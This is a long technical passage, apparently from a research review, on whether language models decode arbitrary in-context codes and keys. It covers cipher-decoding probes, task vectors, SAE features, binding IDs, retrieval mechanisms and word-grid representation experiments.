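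The proof concerns an ideal predictor. Training pushes a network to match that predictor's output, but the network can't be summing over the 26! (about $4\times10^{26}$) possible keys for the English alphabet one by one. The proof therefore explains why the model should behave as if it were deciphering, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the model's activations contain the deciphered letters.

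### Reading out the key

A lexinvariant model continues a coded text in the same code, so the key is not visible in its output. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a probe to recover the key.

1. They froze the model, ran it on ordinary text with random embeddings, and took the final-layer activation at each character.
2. They passed each activation through a two-layer MLP and compared the result with a second set of embeddings, which they learned along with the probe and kept the same for all texts. They trained the probe for 10,000 steps to name the current character.
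3. They enciphered text by substituting its lowercase letters and used the probe to decipher each position.
4. Within a window of 100 characters, they took the most frequent reading of each cipher letter.

The vote is easy to work through with three letters. Suppose the code writes "a" as "k", "n" as "w" and "t" as "q". "Ant tan ant" becomes "kwq qkw kwq", and suppose the probe reads the nine letters as n, n, t, t, a, n, a, t, t. Counting the readings of each cipher letter gives a small key matrix:

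| Cipher letter | Read as "a" | Read as "n" | Read as "t" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| w | 0 | 2 | 1 | n |
| q | 0 | 0 | 3 | t |

The probe got seven of nine letters right, but the vote recovers the whole key. If three readings are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two are right 89.6% of the time. Readings from one window share most of their context, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the gain from voting is probably smaller. Still, the 99.6% is the precision of the vote, and single readings may be less accurate.

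Huang and colleagues measured precision over 1,000 texts, using the last window of each. Precision was lower in earlier windows and generally rose with context. The measure covers only the letters that occur in the window, and a letter that makes up one character in a thousand is missing from about 90% of windows this long. One text therefore yields a partial key, without some of the rare letters. To get a full key, the researchers pooled the last windows of 1,000 texts with the same cipher and voted again.

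The vote can give two cipher letters the same plaintext letter. *ALICE* (Shen and Smith, 2025) reports this problem in a network trained to solve letter ciphers, which in one puzzle read both "M" and "Z" as "U". A second version of the network produces a one-to-one key in its last step, which can be read without a probe. On texts under 128 characters, it got 1.27% of characters wrong, compared with 1.09% for the first version, counting spaces and punctuation, which the cipher leaves unchanged. But the designers built the second version to output such a key, so it is not evidence that networks form one-to-one keys on their own.

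### What the probe found

Huang and colleagues' probe could not have memorized which vector means "e", because the embeddings change with every text. It can use only information that the model stores the same way for every text. Its success therefore shows that the model translates arbitrary symbols into a stable internal representation of letters. This success is much better evidence of decoding than the rank difference in the word-substitution test.

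The probe's readings also change as evidence comes in. In one text, "z" replaced "b", so that Joe was "carrying a zat". The probabilities were roughly uniform at first, then narrowed to a few letters, including "b", "h", "c" and "m". By the end, after phrases such as "zy wind" and "zackward", the probe favored "b". In another text, "z" replaced "r", and a man in a "pazk" had a "zat". The probe favored "c" until the word "zight" made "r" the better reading. If the probe recognized only the symbol, its answer would not have changed within a text.

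But each reading gives one value of $c^{-1}$, for the letter at that position, and the researchers built the matrix from many readings. To test whether a single activation ever contains the full key, one could train a probe to report what "k" stands for at a position where the current letter is "w".

The experiment also doesn't establish that the model uses the letters the probe decodes. It included no swap or ablation, and either would have been hard to interpret at the final layer. The only step left after that layer is choosing the next symbol, so information there about the current letter may well go unused. A better test would find the plaintext in a middle layer and change it there. If the model uses the plaintext, changing a "t" to a "q" should make it predict the symbol for "u" next.

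### When the prompt supplies the pairs

Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, also claim that a model represents a key internally, on much weaker grounds. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on prompts that alternate cipher letters with their plaintext:

$$c_1,\,m_1,\,c_2,\,m_2,\,\dots,\,c_\ell,\,m_\ell,\,c_{\ell+1}$$

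The model has to supply $m_{\ell+1}$. As in the dax prompt, the answer is in plain sight if the cipher letter has occurred before.

Korrapati and colleagues compared the model with two simple decoders on substitution ciphers. Both look up earlier pairs. When a letter has no earlier pair, one leaves it undecoded and the other guesses the most common unused English letter. The model did slightly better than both. Korrapati and colleagues argue that the model cannot have memorized the keys, since there are 26! possible keys and each prompt had a new one. They conclude that it builds "an internal representation of the key" and applies it to letters not yet seen.

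The argument rules out memorized keys, but a model that looks up pairs in the prompt can work without memorizing or assembling a key. For an unseen letter, the earlier pairs only rule out plaintext letters that are already taken. Patterns in English can also help. If the plaintext so far ends in "th", then "e" is a good guess. When the researchers used random letters instead of English, the model performed about as well as the simple decoders, as we'd expect if it only looked up pairs.

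Their results on the Vigenère cipher say more about the procedure. This cipher moves each letter along the alphabet by a number of places, and the list of numbers repeats. With a key length of 3, for instance, the first, fourth and seventh letters all move by the same amount. Korrapati and colleagues trained one model on keys of length 32 and another on lengths from 4 to 32:

| Training keys | Test | Result |
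|---|---|---|
| Length 32 | Length 32, English | 100% after 32 pairs, and better than the simple decoders before that |
| Length 32 | Length 32, random letters | 100% after 32 pairs, but close to the frequency decoder before that |
| Length 32 | Length 16 | High accuracy only after 32 pairs, although 16 are enough |
| Length 32 | Length 20 | Near chance however many pairs it saw |
| Lengths 4 to 32 | Lengths 4 to 32 | About 70% even after 1,535 pairs, where a simple search over key lengths reached 100% |

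A simple procedure would explain the results of the model trained on length 32. The model could look back 32 pairs, work out the shift there, and use it again. A key of length 16 also repeats every 32 letters, so the procedure works from the 33rd letter on. With a key of length 20, the shift 32 places back belongs to a different part of the key and is usually wrong. The researchers describe a bias toward a 32-position period. A model that uses this procedure decodes perfectly without ever combining the 32 shifts into a full key.

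Korrapati and colleagues give only behavioral evidence for an internal key. They report accuracy curves and the size of the key space, but no probes, ablations or other measurements of activations. Their results are consistent with an internal key, but a series of separate look-ups would explain them at least as well.

### Answering without a key

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) examined a model's activations and found that it solves problems with arbitrary symbols largely by tracking how the symbols relate to one another. The problems come from groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition. For example, the hours on a three-hour clock form a group with elements 0, 1 and 2, where 1 + 2 = 0. For each sequence, the researchers randomly assigned letters to the elements of one or more groups, then listed facts such as "kw=q". With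 16 letters and up to 200 facts per sequence, a four-layer transformer learned to complete new facts almost perfectly, even for eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

If the same fact appears earlier, the model copies the answer. Todd and colleagues patched each attention head's output from a sequence where copying works into one where it doesn't. One head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. That head also copies from the reversed fact, using "wk=q" to answer "kw=", with an average effect of 0.48. In some groups the order matters, so the reversed fact can have a different answer. On reversed facts from these groups, the head's top choice matched the letter it attended to most in 97% of cases, but was right in only 32.5%.

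The model can't copy the answer to a new fact, but some new facts involve an identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. For these, one attention head makes both letters in the question more likely as answers, and the copying head makes the letter that earlier facts show to be the identity less likely. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates questions with an identity element from those without. When they added this direction on 5,000 questions with no identity element, the model answered with one of the question's own letters 99.2% of the time. When they also planted a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the model gave the right letter 96.1% of the time. When the false fact made the right letter look like the identity, the model gave the left letter only 79.6% of the time.

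Other facts can be solved by elimination. Let "q", "k" and "w" stand for 0, 1 and 2 on the three-hour clock, and suppose the prompt has "kk=w" and "kq=k". To answer "kw=", the model can list the letters in their group, "q", "k" and "w". Combining "k" with different letters of a group always gives different results. Since "kk" gives "w" and "kq" gives "k", "kw" must give "q".

To test this, Todd and colleagues looked for a small set of directions that carries the list of candidates. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace so that swapping only this part of the activation between two sequences would produce the answer expected from one sequence's candidates and the other's eliminations. The swap gave that answer about 99.9% of the time. A second subspace did the same for the eliminated letters, but it worked only about 75% of the time until the researchers excluded questions with an identity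 element, which the model seems to solve differently. Some success was likely because they trained the subspaces to make the swaps work, but subspaces at most other places in the model failed. This is strong causal evidence of a kind that neither cipher study offers.

None of these procedures requires knowing which element a letter stands for, and the facts often don't determine this. On the three-hour clock, every true statement stays true if the names of 1 and 2 are exchanged (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 2 + 2 = 1). A probe for the experimenter's original assignment therefore could not fully succeed, and its failure would not be evidence of a flaw in either the probe or the model. Ciphers are different because a long enough English text normally has only one sensible decipherment.

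Todd and colleagues' account is incomplete. The model correctly answered only about 60% of questions solvable by chaining several facts together, and they did not trace how it answers these. The model also did slightly better overall than their proposed procedures could explain.

### Why pretrained models are a different case

All these networks could do well in training only by working out new symbols. Shen and Smith's experiments suggest that learning to do this depends on the variety of keys in training. With the same amount of training, a network trained on 1,500 different ciphers could solve new ones, while a network trained on 1,000 did not reach high accuracy on them. They also found that fixed embeddings worked as well as embeddings that adapt to each text, so fixed embeddings do not by themselves prevent a pretrained model from working out new symbols. The difference is that a pretrained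 model's training mostly rewards giving "apple" its usual meaning.

Behavioral evidence supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 failed on the letter cipher of Bafna and colleagues, and Shen and Smith report that general language models often break the one-to-one rule. Huang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using a look-up task much like the dax prompt. With symbols drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their lexinvariant model got 92.1% right and an ordinary model of the same size got 21.5%. Part of this gap came from rare tokens. When the researchers drew symbols in proportion to their usual frequency, the ordinary model rose to 61.2%, and in one version with single characters it beat the lexinvariant model. These models were small, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models do on look-up tasks.

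Activations are also harder to interpret in a pretrained model because they mix information from the prompt with information learned in pretraining, which is why Todd and colleagues trained their own network. Readable words around a code word can also reveal its meaning, but Huang and colleagues' probe had no such clues because every character was arbitrary to the model.

Their probe was also trained with the correct answers as labels. We could do the same on a pretrained model if we used an invented code. The 99.6% shows that a probe trained this way could recover the information, but it is little evidence about methods that have to find features without labels, such as SAEs.

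Huang and colleagues also built an intermediate model, in which only some tokens in each text get random embeddings and the rest keep learned ones. They tested it on general benchmarks. Running the key probe on it would show whether a model still translates unfamiliar symbols into a stable internal form when most of the words around them have their usual meanings.

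## Tasks and word pairs given by example: task vectors, binding and sparse features

A prompt often sets a pretrained model's task with a list of pairs, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". An invented key can take the same form: "dax → red, wug → blue, fep → green, wug →". The first prompt doesn't contain "slow", so the model has to use what it learned about opposites in training. In the second, it can get "blue" only from the examples. Researchers have found compact representations of familiar tasks, some as small as a single SAE feature. For arbitrary pairs, they have mostly found tags and pointers, which help the model locate the right partner but don't contain the key.

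### One vector in place of the examples

In 2023, Roee Hendel, Eric Todd and their respective colleagues independently found that a single vector can often replace the examples in a prompt. Most researchers now call it a task vector. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on $N$ prompts that demonstrate the same task with different words, and record the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer $\ell$.
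2. Average these activations, which removes most of what is particular to any one prompt:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell^{(i)}(\rightarrow)$$

3. Run the model on a prompt without examples, such as "fast →", and add $v$ to the activation at the arrow in layer $\ell$. (Some versions replace the activation instead.)
4. Count how often the model answers correctly, and compare this with its accuracy without the vector and with real examples. Another possible score is the drop in loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

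Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-13B on five kinds of task. On average, the model got 10% of answers right without examples, 72% with a task vector and 82% with four examples and no vector.

They propose that a task vector works like one artificial example, blended from the real ones. Their proofs concern a simplified transformer with linear attention, which estimates a matrix that turns inputs into outputs. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the example inputs and outputs, and $\beta$ gives the weights of the blend, the estimate is proportional to

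$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of the vector $Y\beta$. It therefore can't turn the word $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$ unless $y = x$ or $y = -x$, because both vectors would have to be multiples of $Y\beta$.

To test this on a real model, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their inverses, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". These are the accuracies of Llama-7B, with ten examples in each prompt that demonstrates the task:

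| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present to past tense | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The result is clearest for the upper-case task, where the vector let the model produce the right letter but not determine its case. In the other rows, accuracy with real examples also fell on the mixed task, so task vectors can't be the whole reason for the drop. Accuracy on antonyms, which Dong and colleagues compare to the case $y = -x$, held up better, at 0.83 with examples and 0.73 with the vector.

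The vector scored 0.91 on the unmixed upper-case task, although a literal rank-one matrix would fail there too, because it would turn every letter into a multiple of the same output. The vector probably succeeded because Llama's weights already pair each letter with its capital, and the vector only selects that set of pairs. The weights have no such set for an arbitrary key.

*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) argues for much the same distinction, but its experiment doesn't really test it. Jhingran trained a small network to read a summary of ten examples and adjust GPT-2's activation for each new word. On GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, this method turned present-tense verbs into the past tense with 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for ordinary prompting. From past to present, it reached 85% and prompting only 13%. On antonyms, which the paper treats as arbitrary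 pairs, it reached 35% and prompting 80%.

But unlike an invented key, antonyms aren't arbitrary. These scores are for held-out pairs, so GPT-2-XL must have supplied most of the antonyms from its weights. A held-out pair from an arbitrary key would have no discoverable answer. The result shows that Jhingran's network did poorly at getting GPT-2 to produce antonyms it could already produce. It also conflicts with the results on Llama-7B, where antonym vectors worked well.

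### SAE features for familiar tasks

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried to break task vectors down into SAE features. They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer open model from Google. Their 23 tasks included naming a country's capital, translating words, changing a verb's tense, giving an antonym and picking one item from a list of four.

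Simply passing a task vector through an SAE didn't work well. More than ten features became active on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector had less effect than the original. One reason is that a task vector averages activations from many prompts, while the SAE learned from individual activations. The researchers therefore used the SAE's output only as a starting point and adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimize

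$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{NLL}\big(D(\theta)\big) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

$D(\theta)$ is the vector that the SAE's decoder builds from the weights. The first term is the model's loss on the correct answers when this vector is added to prompts without examples, and the second penalizes using many features. They optimized the weights on 24 pairs and tested them on 24 others. Across several models, this cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features while largely preserving the vector's effect.

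Many of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, such a feature is most active just before the task is completed, as when the antonym feature activates at "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, 90% of these features' total activation fell on the arrows. They also found task-detection features, which had 97% of their activation on the outputs in the example pairs. The task-detection features work best one layer earlier, in layer 11.

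Three kinds of causal test support this account to different degrees.

Adding a single execution feature to a prompt without examples usually helped with one task or a few related ones. The translation tasks shared a general feature for translating from English into a foreign language and needed another feature to specify which language. The published heatmap makes the features look more specific than they are, because the researchers set small effects to zero and left out features that had little effect on any task. The unfiltered results still show a few strong features per task, among many weaker and less specific ones.

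Subtracting features from prompts that did contain examples had much less specific effects, and subtracting features unrelated to the task also considerably reduced performance. So the evidence that an execution feature can trigger a task is stronger than the evidence that the model depends on that feature when the prompt contains examples.

The researchers also removed the detection features while holding the attention patterns fixed. The matching execution features became much less active, as expected if detection feeds into execution. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For some tasks, detection was split among features for particular words, such as one for journalism. The researchers attribute this split to the limits of their SAEs.

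A wider search showed that the model also uses many other features. Keeping 500 nodes, where each node is one feature at one type of token, preserved about 60% of the model's performance on a task, relative to a baseline with all nodes removed. When the search covered only layers 11 and 12, 10 to 60 nodes were enough. Removing the most important nodes for one task mostly left unrelated tasks intact, which is good evidence that the sets are specific to their tasks. However, an explanation made of hundreds of nodes is hard to understand.

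Some detection features also seem to identify a type of output more than a relation between two words. The country detector activates on names such as "Bulgaria" in ordinary news text, with no task under way. In the dax prompt, a similar feature for colors could activate at "red", "blue" and "green" and make the model more likely to answer with a color, but it would not show which color goes with "wug".

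### How tasks separate as a prompt grows

In *Emergence of Abstractions*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how models come to represent one task differently from another. They trained a small transformer on regression problems with 16 input variables. Only four variables mattered in each problem, and the model had to infer from examples which of four possible sets was the right one. At first, its layer-5 activations for the different sets overlapped. When the activations for one set moved apart from the rest, the model began to solve problems with that set more efficiently. After training, inserting the average activation from a different set made the predictions much worse, so the model was using the information about the set to choose how to solve the problem.

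They then gave pretrained Llama and Gemma models two groups of tasks with very similar inputs. In one group, the model had to output the first word in a sentence that was a particular part of speech, such as a noun or verb, without being told which part of speech to look for. In the other, it had to combine two five-digit binary numbers using a hidden operation such as AND or XOR. Each group also had a control with random answers. As the model saw more examples, its activations for different tasks became easier to tell apart. The easier it was to read the task from the activations, the more accurate the model tended to be. Swapping activations and fine-tuning the model gave further evidence that this separation affects performance.

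The binary operations are closer to a code than most familiar tasks. The complete key for AND has only four pairs: 00 → 0, 01 → 0, 10 → 0 and 11 → 1. There are 16 possible keys, and Han and colleagues used six, all with standard names. Their results show that a model can represent which of these six operations a prompt demonstrates, but the model could have learned them all in training. Some of the unused keys have no common name, such as "1 only if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0". Testing those would show whether the same separation appears for less familiar rules.

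SAE features also change as a text gets longer. A note by Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) revisits an earlier finding that a text and its translation activate many of the same features. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greater for longer samples, and they thought this might be because features unrelated to meaning were affecting the score or because the model was building a fuller representation as it read.

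Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. Average sentence length did not change through a paragraph, so any difference should reflect how much text came before. The last sentences usually had more features in common than the first ones did. In unrelated English and French texts, the last sentences had fewer features in common than the first, so the increase in matching paragraphs is unlikely to come from features that become active late in any text. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model has a richer understanding later in the context, although Anthropic asks readers to treat its monthly updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

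The models had learned both languages in training, so this experiment doesn't show that features adapt to a new code. But its design would suit the word-substitution ciphers of Fang and colleagues. Researchers could compare the features of a review with those of its coded version, early and late in the prompt, for both the reversible and irreversible ciphers. If the overlap rose only for the reversible cipher, features for the plaintext would be activating as the model learned the code. Repetition of the code words alone could produce the rise in the logit-lens test, but it would not obviously produce this result.

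### Tags that join two words

Work on binding is more relevant to arbitrary keys because it concerns pairs that only the prompt provides. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30b prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The model can link Thailand to Bangkok using its training, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the prompt.

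One might expect the activation at "Thailand" to contain "Bob". Feng and Steinhardt propose instead that the model gives both words the same abstract tag, or binding ID, and later looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. If $e$ is the name, $a$ the country and $k$ the number of the pair, the activations that matter are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

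Each activation is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the tag. Neither vector contains the meaning of the other word in the pair.

The researchers tested this by swapping activations between prompts. Suppose another prompt begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. The researchers replaced the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy" and kept the other stored activations fixed. The model then linked Alice to Italy, because both countries were in the first pair of their prompt and so had the same tag. If the link had relied on the activation at "Italy" containing "Carol", the swap should not have worked.

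In a second experiment, Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags and left the words alone. They averaged the difference between activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their tags. The same can be done with the names. The table gives the accuracy with which the model answered according to the original pairs:

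| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, in all three conditions | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the answers almost completely, and exchanging both restored the original pairs. This is strong causal evidence for the tags, and the second exchange is a good control for the size of the change.

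The tags are also largely independent of what they join. With three pairs in the prompt, replacing the tag differences from the capitals task with ones measured on a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy, while random directions gave 31%, about chance. An SAE feature for such a tag would therefore stand for something like "belongs to the second pair". It would be active at "wug" and "blue" in the dax prompt, and at the second pair in any other list. Someone who found it would learn how the model keeps track of pairs, but nothing about the code.

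Feng and Steinhardt found these tags in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but they also describe a question-answering task in which the model binds words in another way. Most of their detailed tests used only two or three pairs, while a letter cipher has 26.

### Retrieval from longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of words and found that models don't rely only on a group's place in the list. They separated three possible signals by inserting an activation from one prompt into another. The first prompt reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and asks what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second prompt and inserted it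 into the first. The answer then depends on what that activation carries:

- If it carries the place in the list, the answer is "jam", because Ann came second in the second prompt and jam is second in the first.
- If it carries the name in the question, the answer is "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first prompt.
- If it carries a pointer to the answer word, the answer is "pie", wherever "pie" appears in the first prompt.

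Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The positional mechanism, which is close to a binding ID, dominated at the beginning and end of a 20-group list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from neighboring groups, as though position were encoded only approximately. These results come from tests in which the researchers made the three signals conflict, whereas in an unaltered prompt all three point to the same answer.

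They then built a model of the score for the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The three mechanisms favor groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional signal spreads over neighboring groups, while the other two each favor a single group. The predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. The swap experiments gave similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

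Word order determines which of the two sharper signals matters more. When the answer comes last in its group, as "blue" does in "wug = blue", the model mostly uses the lexical signal. Because "blue" comes after "wug", its activation can carry information about "wug", much as it does in the induction-head account. When the answer comes first, its activation can't carry that information, and the model relies on the reflexive signal instead. A key written as "blue = wug" may therefore lead the model to decode "wug" using a different signal, even though the key contains the same pairs.

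The reflexive signal also makes plaintext harder to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap with "cod" as the answer in the second prompt, a word that was not in the first. The inserted activation did not make the model answer "cod" at the usual layer, but it did one layer later. The earlier activation carried a pointer that worked only if "cod" was somewhere in the prompt, while the later one carried the answer itself. A method that looks for the plaintext in the earlier layer might therefore find nothing, even though swapping that activation changes which plaintext the model retrieves.

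### Whether an arbitrary key has a feature

The evidence on familiar tasks and on binding suggests that the model handles familiar tasks and arbitrary keys differently. For a familiar task, a feature or a task vector can select knowledge in the weights, so a name such as "give the antonym" describes most of what the feature does. For an arbitrary key, the model can leave the pairs in the prompt and use attention to find the one it needs. In that case, no single feature would represent the key, although there could be features for the kind of answer, the place in the list or the act of looking something up.

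The second half of this picture has less support than the first. The binding experiments do use arbitrary pairs, since training could not have determined where this particular Bob lives. But they use ordinary words in ordinary sentences, and they show how the model retrieves one partner without ruling out that it also represents the whole set. Kharlapenko and colleagues included no invented key among their 23 tasks, and they acknowledge that their account assumes the model is identifying a task rather than learning one. They also measured effects on all the example pairs after the first, instead of only the last, partly to reduce the influence of mechanisms that copy from earlier in the prompt. That was sensible for familiar tasks, but a model decoding an arbitrary key would probably depend on those mechanisms.

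A single activation has enough space to store a key. Specifying one of the 26! possible letter keys takes about 88 bits, and an activation often has several thousand numbers. In the algebra network of Todd and colleagues, a 16-dimensional part of one activation held a set of candidate letters gathered from the prompt. A pretrained model might store a key in a similar way, especially if the key has its own structure, as an invented map of words does.

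A modified task-vector experiment could test this. Researchers would take ten English words with their French translations, shuffle the French words among them, and use the same shuffled key in every prompt. They would extract the vector from prompts that list all ten pairs but end with a word other than "dog", so that it couldn't just contain the answer for "dog". They would then insert it into "dog →" with no examples. If the model gives the shuffled partner of "dog", the vector carries at least that pair. If it gives the real translation, the vector selects the familiar translation task despite the examples, and if it gives French words at random, the vector carries only the kind of answer. Repeating the test for all ten words would show how much of the key fits into one vector that the model can use.

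## An invented map of words, and whether the model uses it

The experiments on word pairs did not find a whole key stored in the model, and a model that looks up pairs one at a time doesn't need one. An invented map is a better test because a model that has learned every word's position might arrange its activations in the same layout, where researchers could see it. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found such a layout in Llama 3.1 8B, but later work makes it doubtful that the model uses the layout. Most of the model's success seems to come from copying pairs of neighboring words, and the open models tested so far do badly on tasks that copying can't solve.

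### A grid of unrelated words

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words on a grid, in positions unrelated to their meanings:

$$\begin{array}{cccc}
\text{apple} & \text{bird} & \text{car} & \text{egg}\\
\text{house} & \text{milk} & \text{plane} & \text{opera}\\
\text{box} & \text{sand} & \text{sun} & \text{mango}\\
\text{rock} & \text{math} & \text{code} & \text{phone}
\end{array}$$

They then took a random walk over it, moving at each step to a neighboring word above, below, left or right. The words along the way, up to 1,400 of them, became the prompt: "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera ..." The prompt contains no instructions and does not mention a grid. The key is the assignment of words to positions, and the model can infer it only from which words follow each other. Even a perfect reader could recover the key only up to rotation and reflection, because turning or flipping the grid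 leaves every word with the same neighbors.

The score is the total probability the model gives to valid next words. After "apple", the only valid words are "bird" and "house", so a model that gives them 0.5 and 0.3 scores 0.8. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.2.

To look for the map, the researchers ran the model on a batch of walks, one starting from each word. They collected the activations at one layer over the last 50 words and averaged them for each word, which gave 16 vectors. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the 16 vectors along the first two directions.

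As the prompt grew, the points at layer 26 of 32 moved into a recognizable grid. The grid was somewhat wider in the middle, where the walk passes more often. The researchers found matching layouts for a ring of ten words and a honeycomb of 30, and in other Llama and Gemma models. For the ring, the points for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching the words' assigned positions.

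Some words already have a layout from training. Llama represents the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days onto a new ring, the old circle stayed in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still predicted neighbors on the new ring well. Anyone searching for an invented code made of ordinary words may therefore find that the strongest directions in the activations still reflect the words' usual meanings.

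### Dirichlet energy and the claim about cause

A plot can flatter a weak pattern, so Park and colleagues also measured the match with Dirichlet energy:

$$E_G(H)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbors on the map and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the activations of neighboring words move closer together. It would also fall to zero if all 16 words had the same vector, but then the activations wouldn't encode the map. The researchers ruled this out by pointing to the distinct points in their plots and the model's high accuracy, and they got similar but noisier results after standardizing the activations.

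A simpler safeguard appears in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), which divides the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words:

$$\tilde E_G(H)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}$$

This score is low only if neighbors are closer to each other than to the rest. On the 4-by-4 grid, 24 of the 120 pairs are neighbors, so 16 equally distant vectors would score 0.20.

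In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the activations reorganize in a way "that allows the model to perform well" on the task. But this timing is weak evidence that the reorganization caused the rise in accuracy, since something earlier could have caused both.

They did consider a simpler explanation, that the model copies a word's neighbors from earlier in the prompt. They compared its accuracy with that of a perfect copier, which is always right if the current word has already appeared. With $n$ words on the map and $l$ words in the prompt, they put the chance of that at

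$$p_{\text{seen}}=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

The model's accuracy did not follow this curve, or a similar one for a copier that needs the word to appear twice. It rose slowly at first and then more steeply.

This comparison only rules out a copier that is perfect after one or two examples. For 16 words, the formula gives 99.8% after 100 words of text, whereas Llama reaches 90% only after about 1,000. Doing worse than perfect copying isn't evidence of a more sophisticated method, because a copier that grows more confident with repetition would also improve gradually. Yan and colleagues found that kind of growth when they repeated phrases to LLaMA-7B. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the word grid, presents its copying curves more cautiously, as showing when copying becomes possible and not as a limit on what a model could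 learn about the graph.

### Switching off the heads that copy

Any two consecutive words in a random walk are neighbors. If "bird" followed "apple" once, "bird" is a valid answer whenever "apple" comes up again, so previous-token heads and induction heads are enough to solve the task. Arditi (2026) tested this on the same model and grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*.

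Arditi first scored all 1,024 of the model's attention heads on random tokens repeated in the same order, to see which ones behaved most like induction heads or previous-token heads. The next step was to set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero, run the model on 16 walks, and check both the accuracy and the PCA plot:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy, approximately | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
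| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |
| Random heads, up to 32 | 0.85 | Not reported |

The result for the 32 induction heads is the most informative. The grid survived but accuracy fell by more than half, so having the grid is not enough to predict the next word well. The result for the previous-token heads is harder to interpret because the grid and most of the accuracy disappeared together. We would expect this if the model needed the grid to predict the next word, but also if the heads contributed separately to the grid and to the predictions.

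In the abstract on the conference's site, Arditi writes that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance. That claim is stronger than the ablation results support. With the top 32 induction heads turned off, accuracy was still about twice chance and kept rising with more context. Weaker induction heads outside the top 32 could explain this, but so could some other mechanism. With the previous-token heads turned off, accuracy stopped improving altogether.

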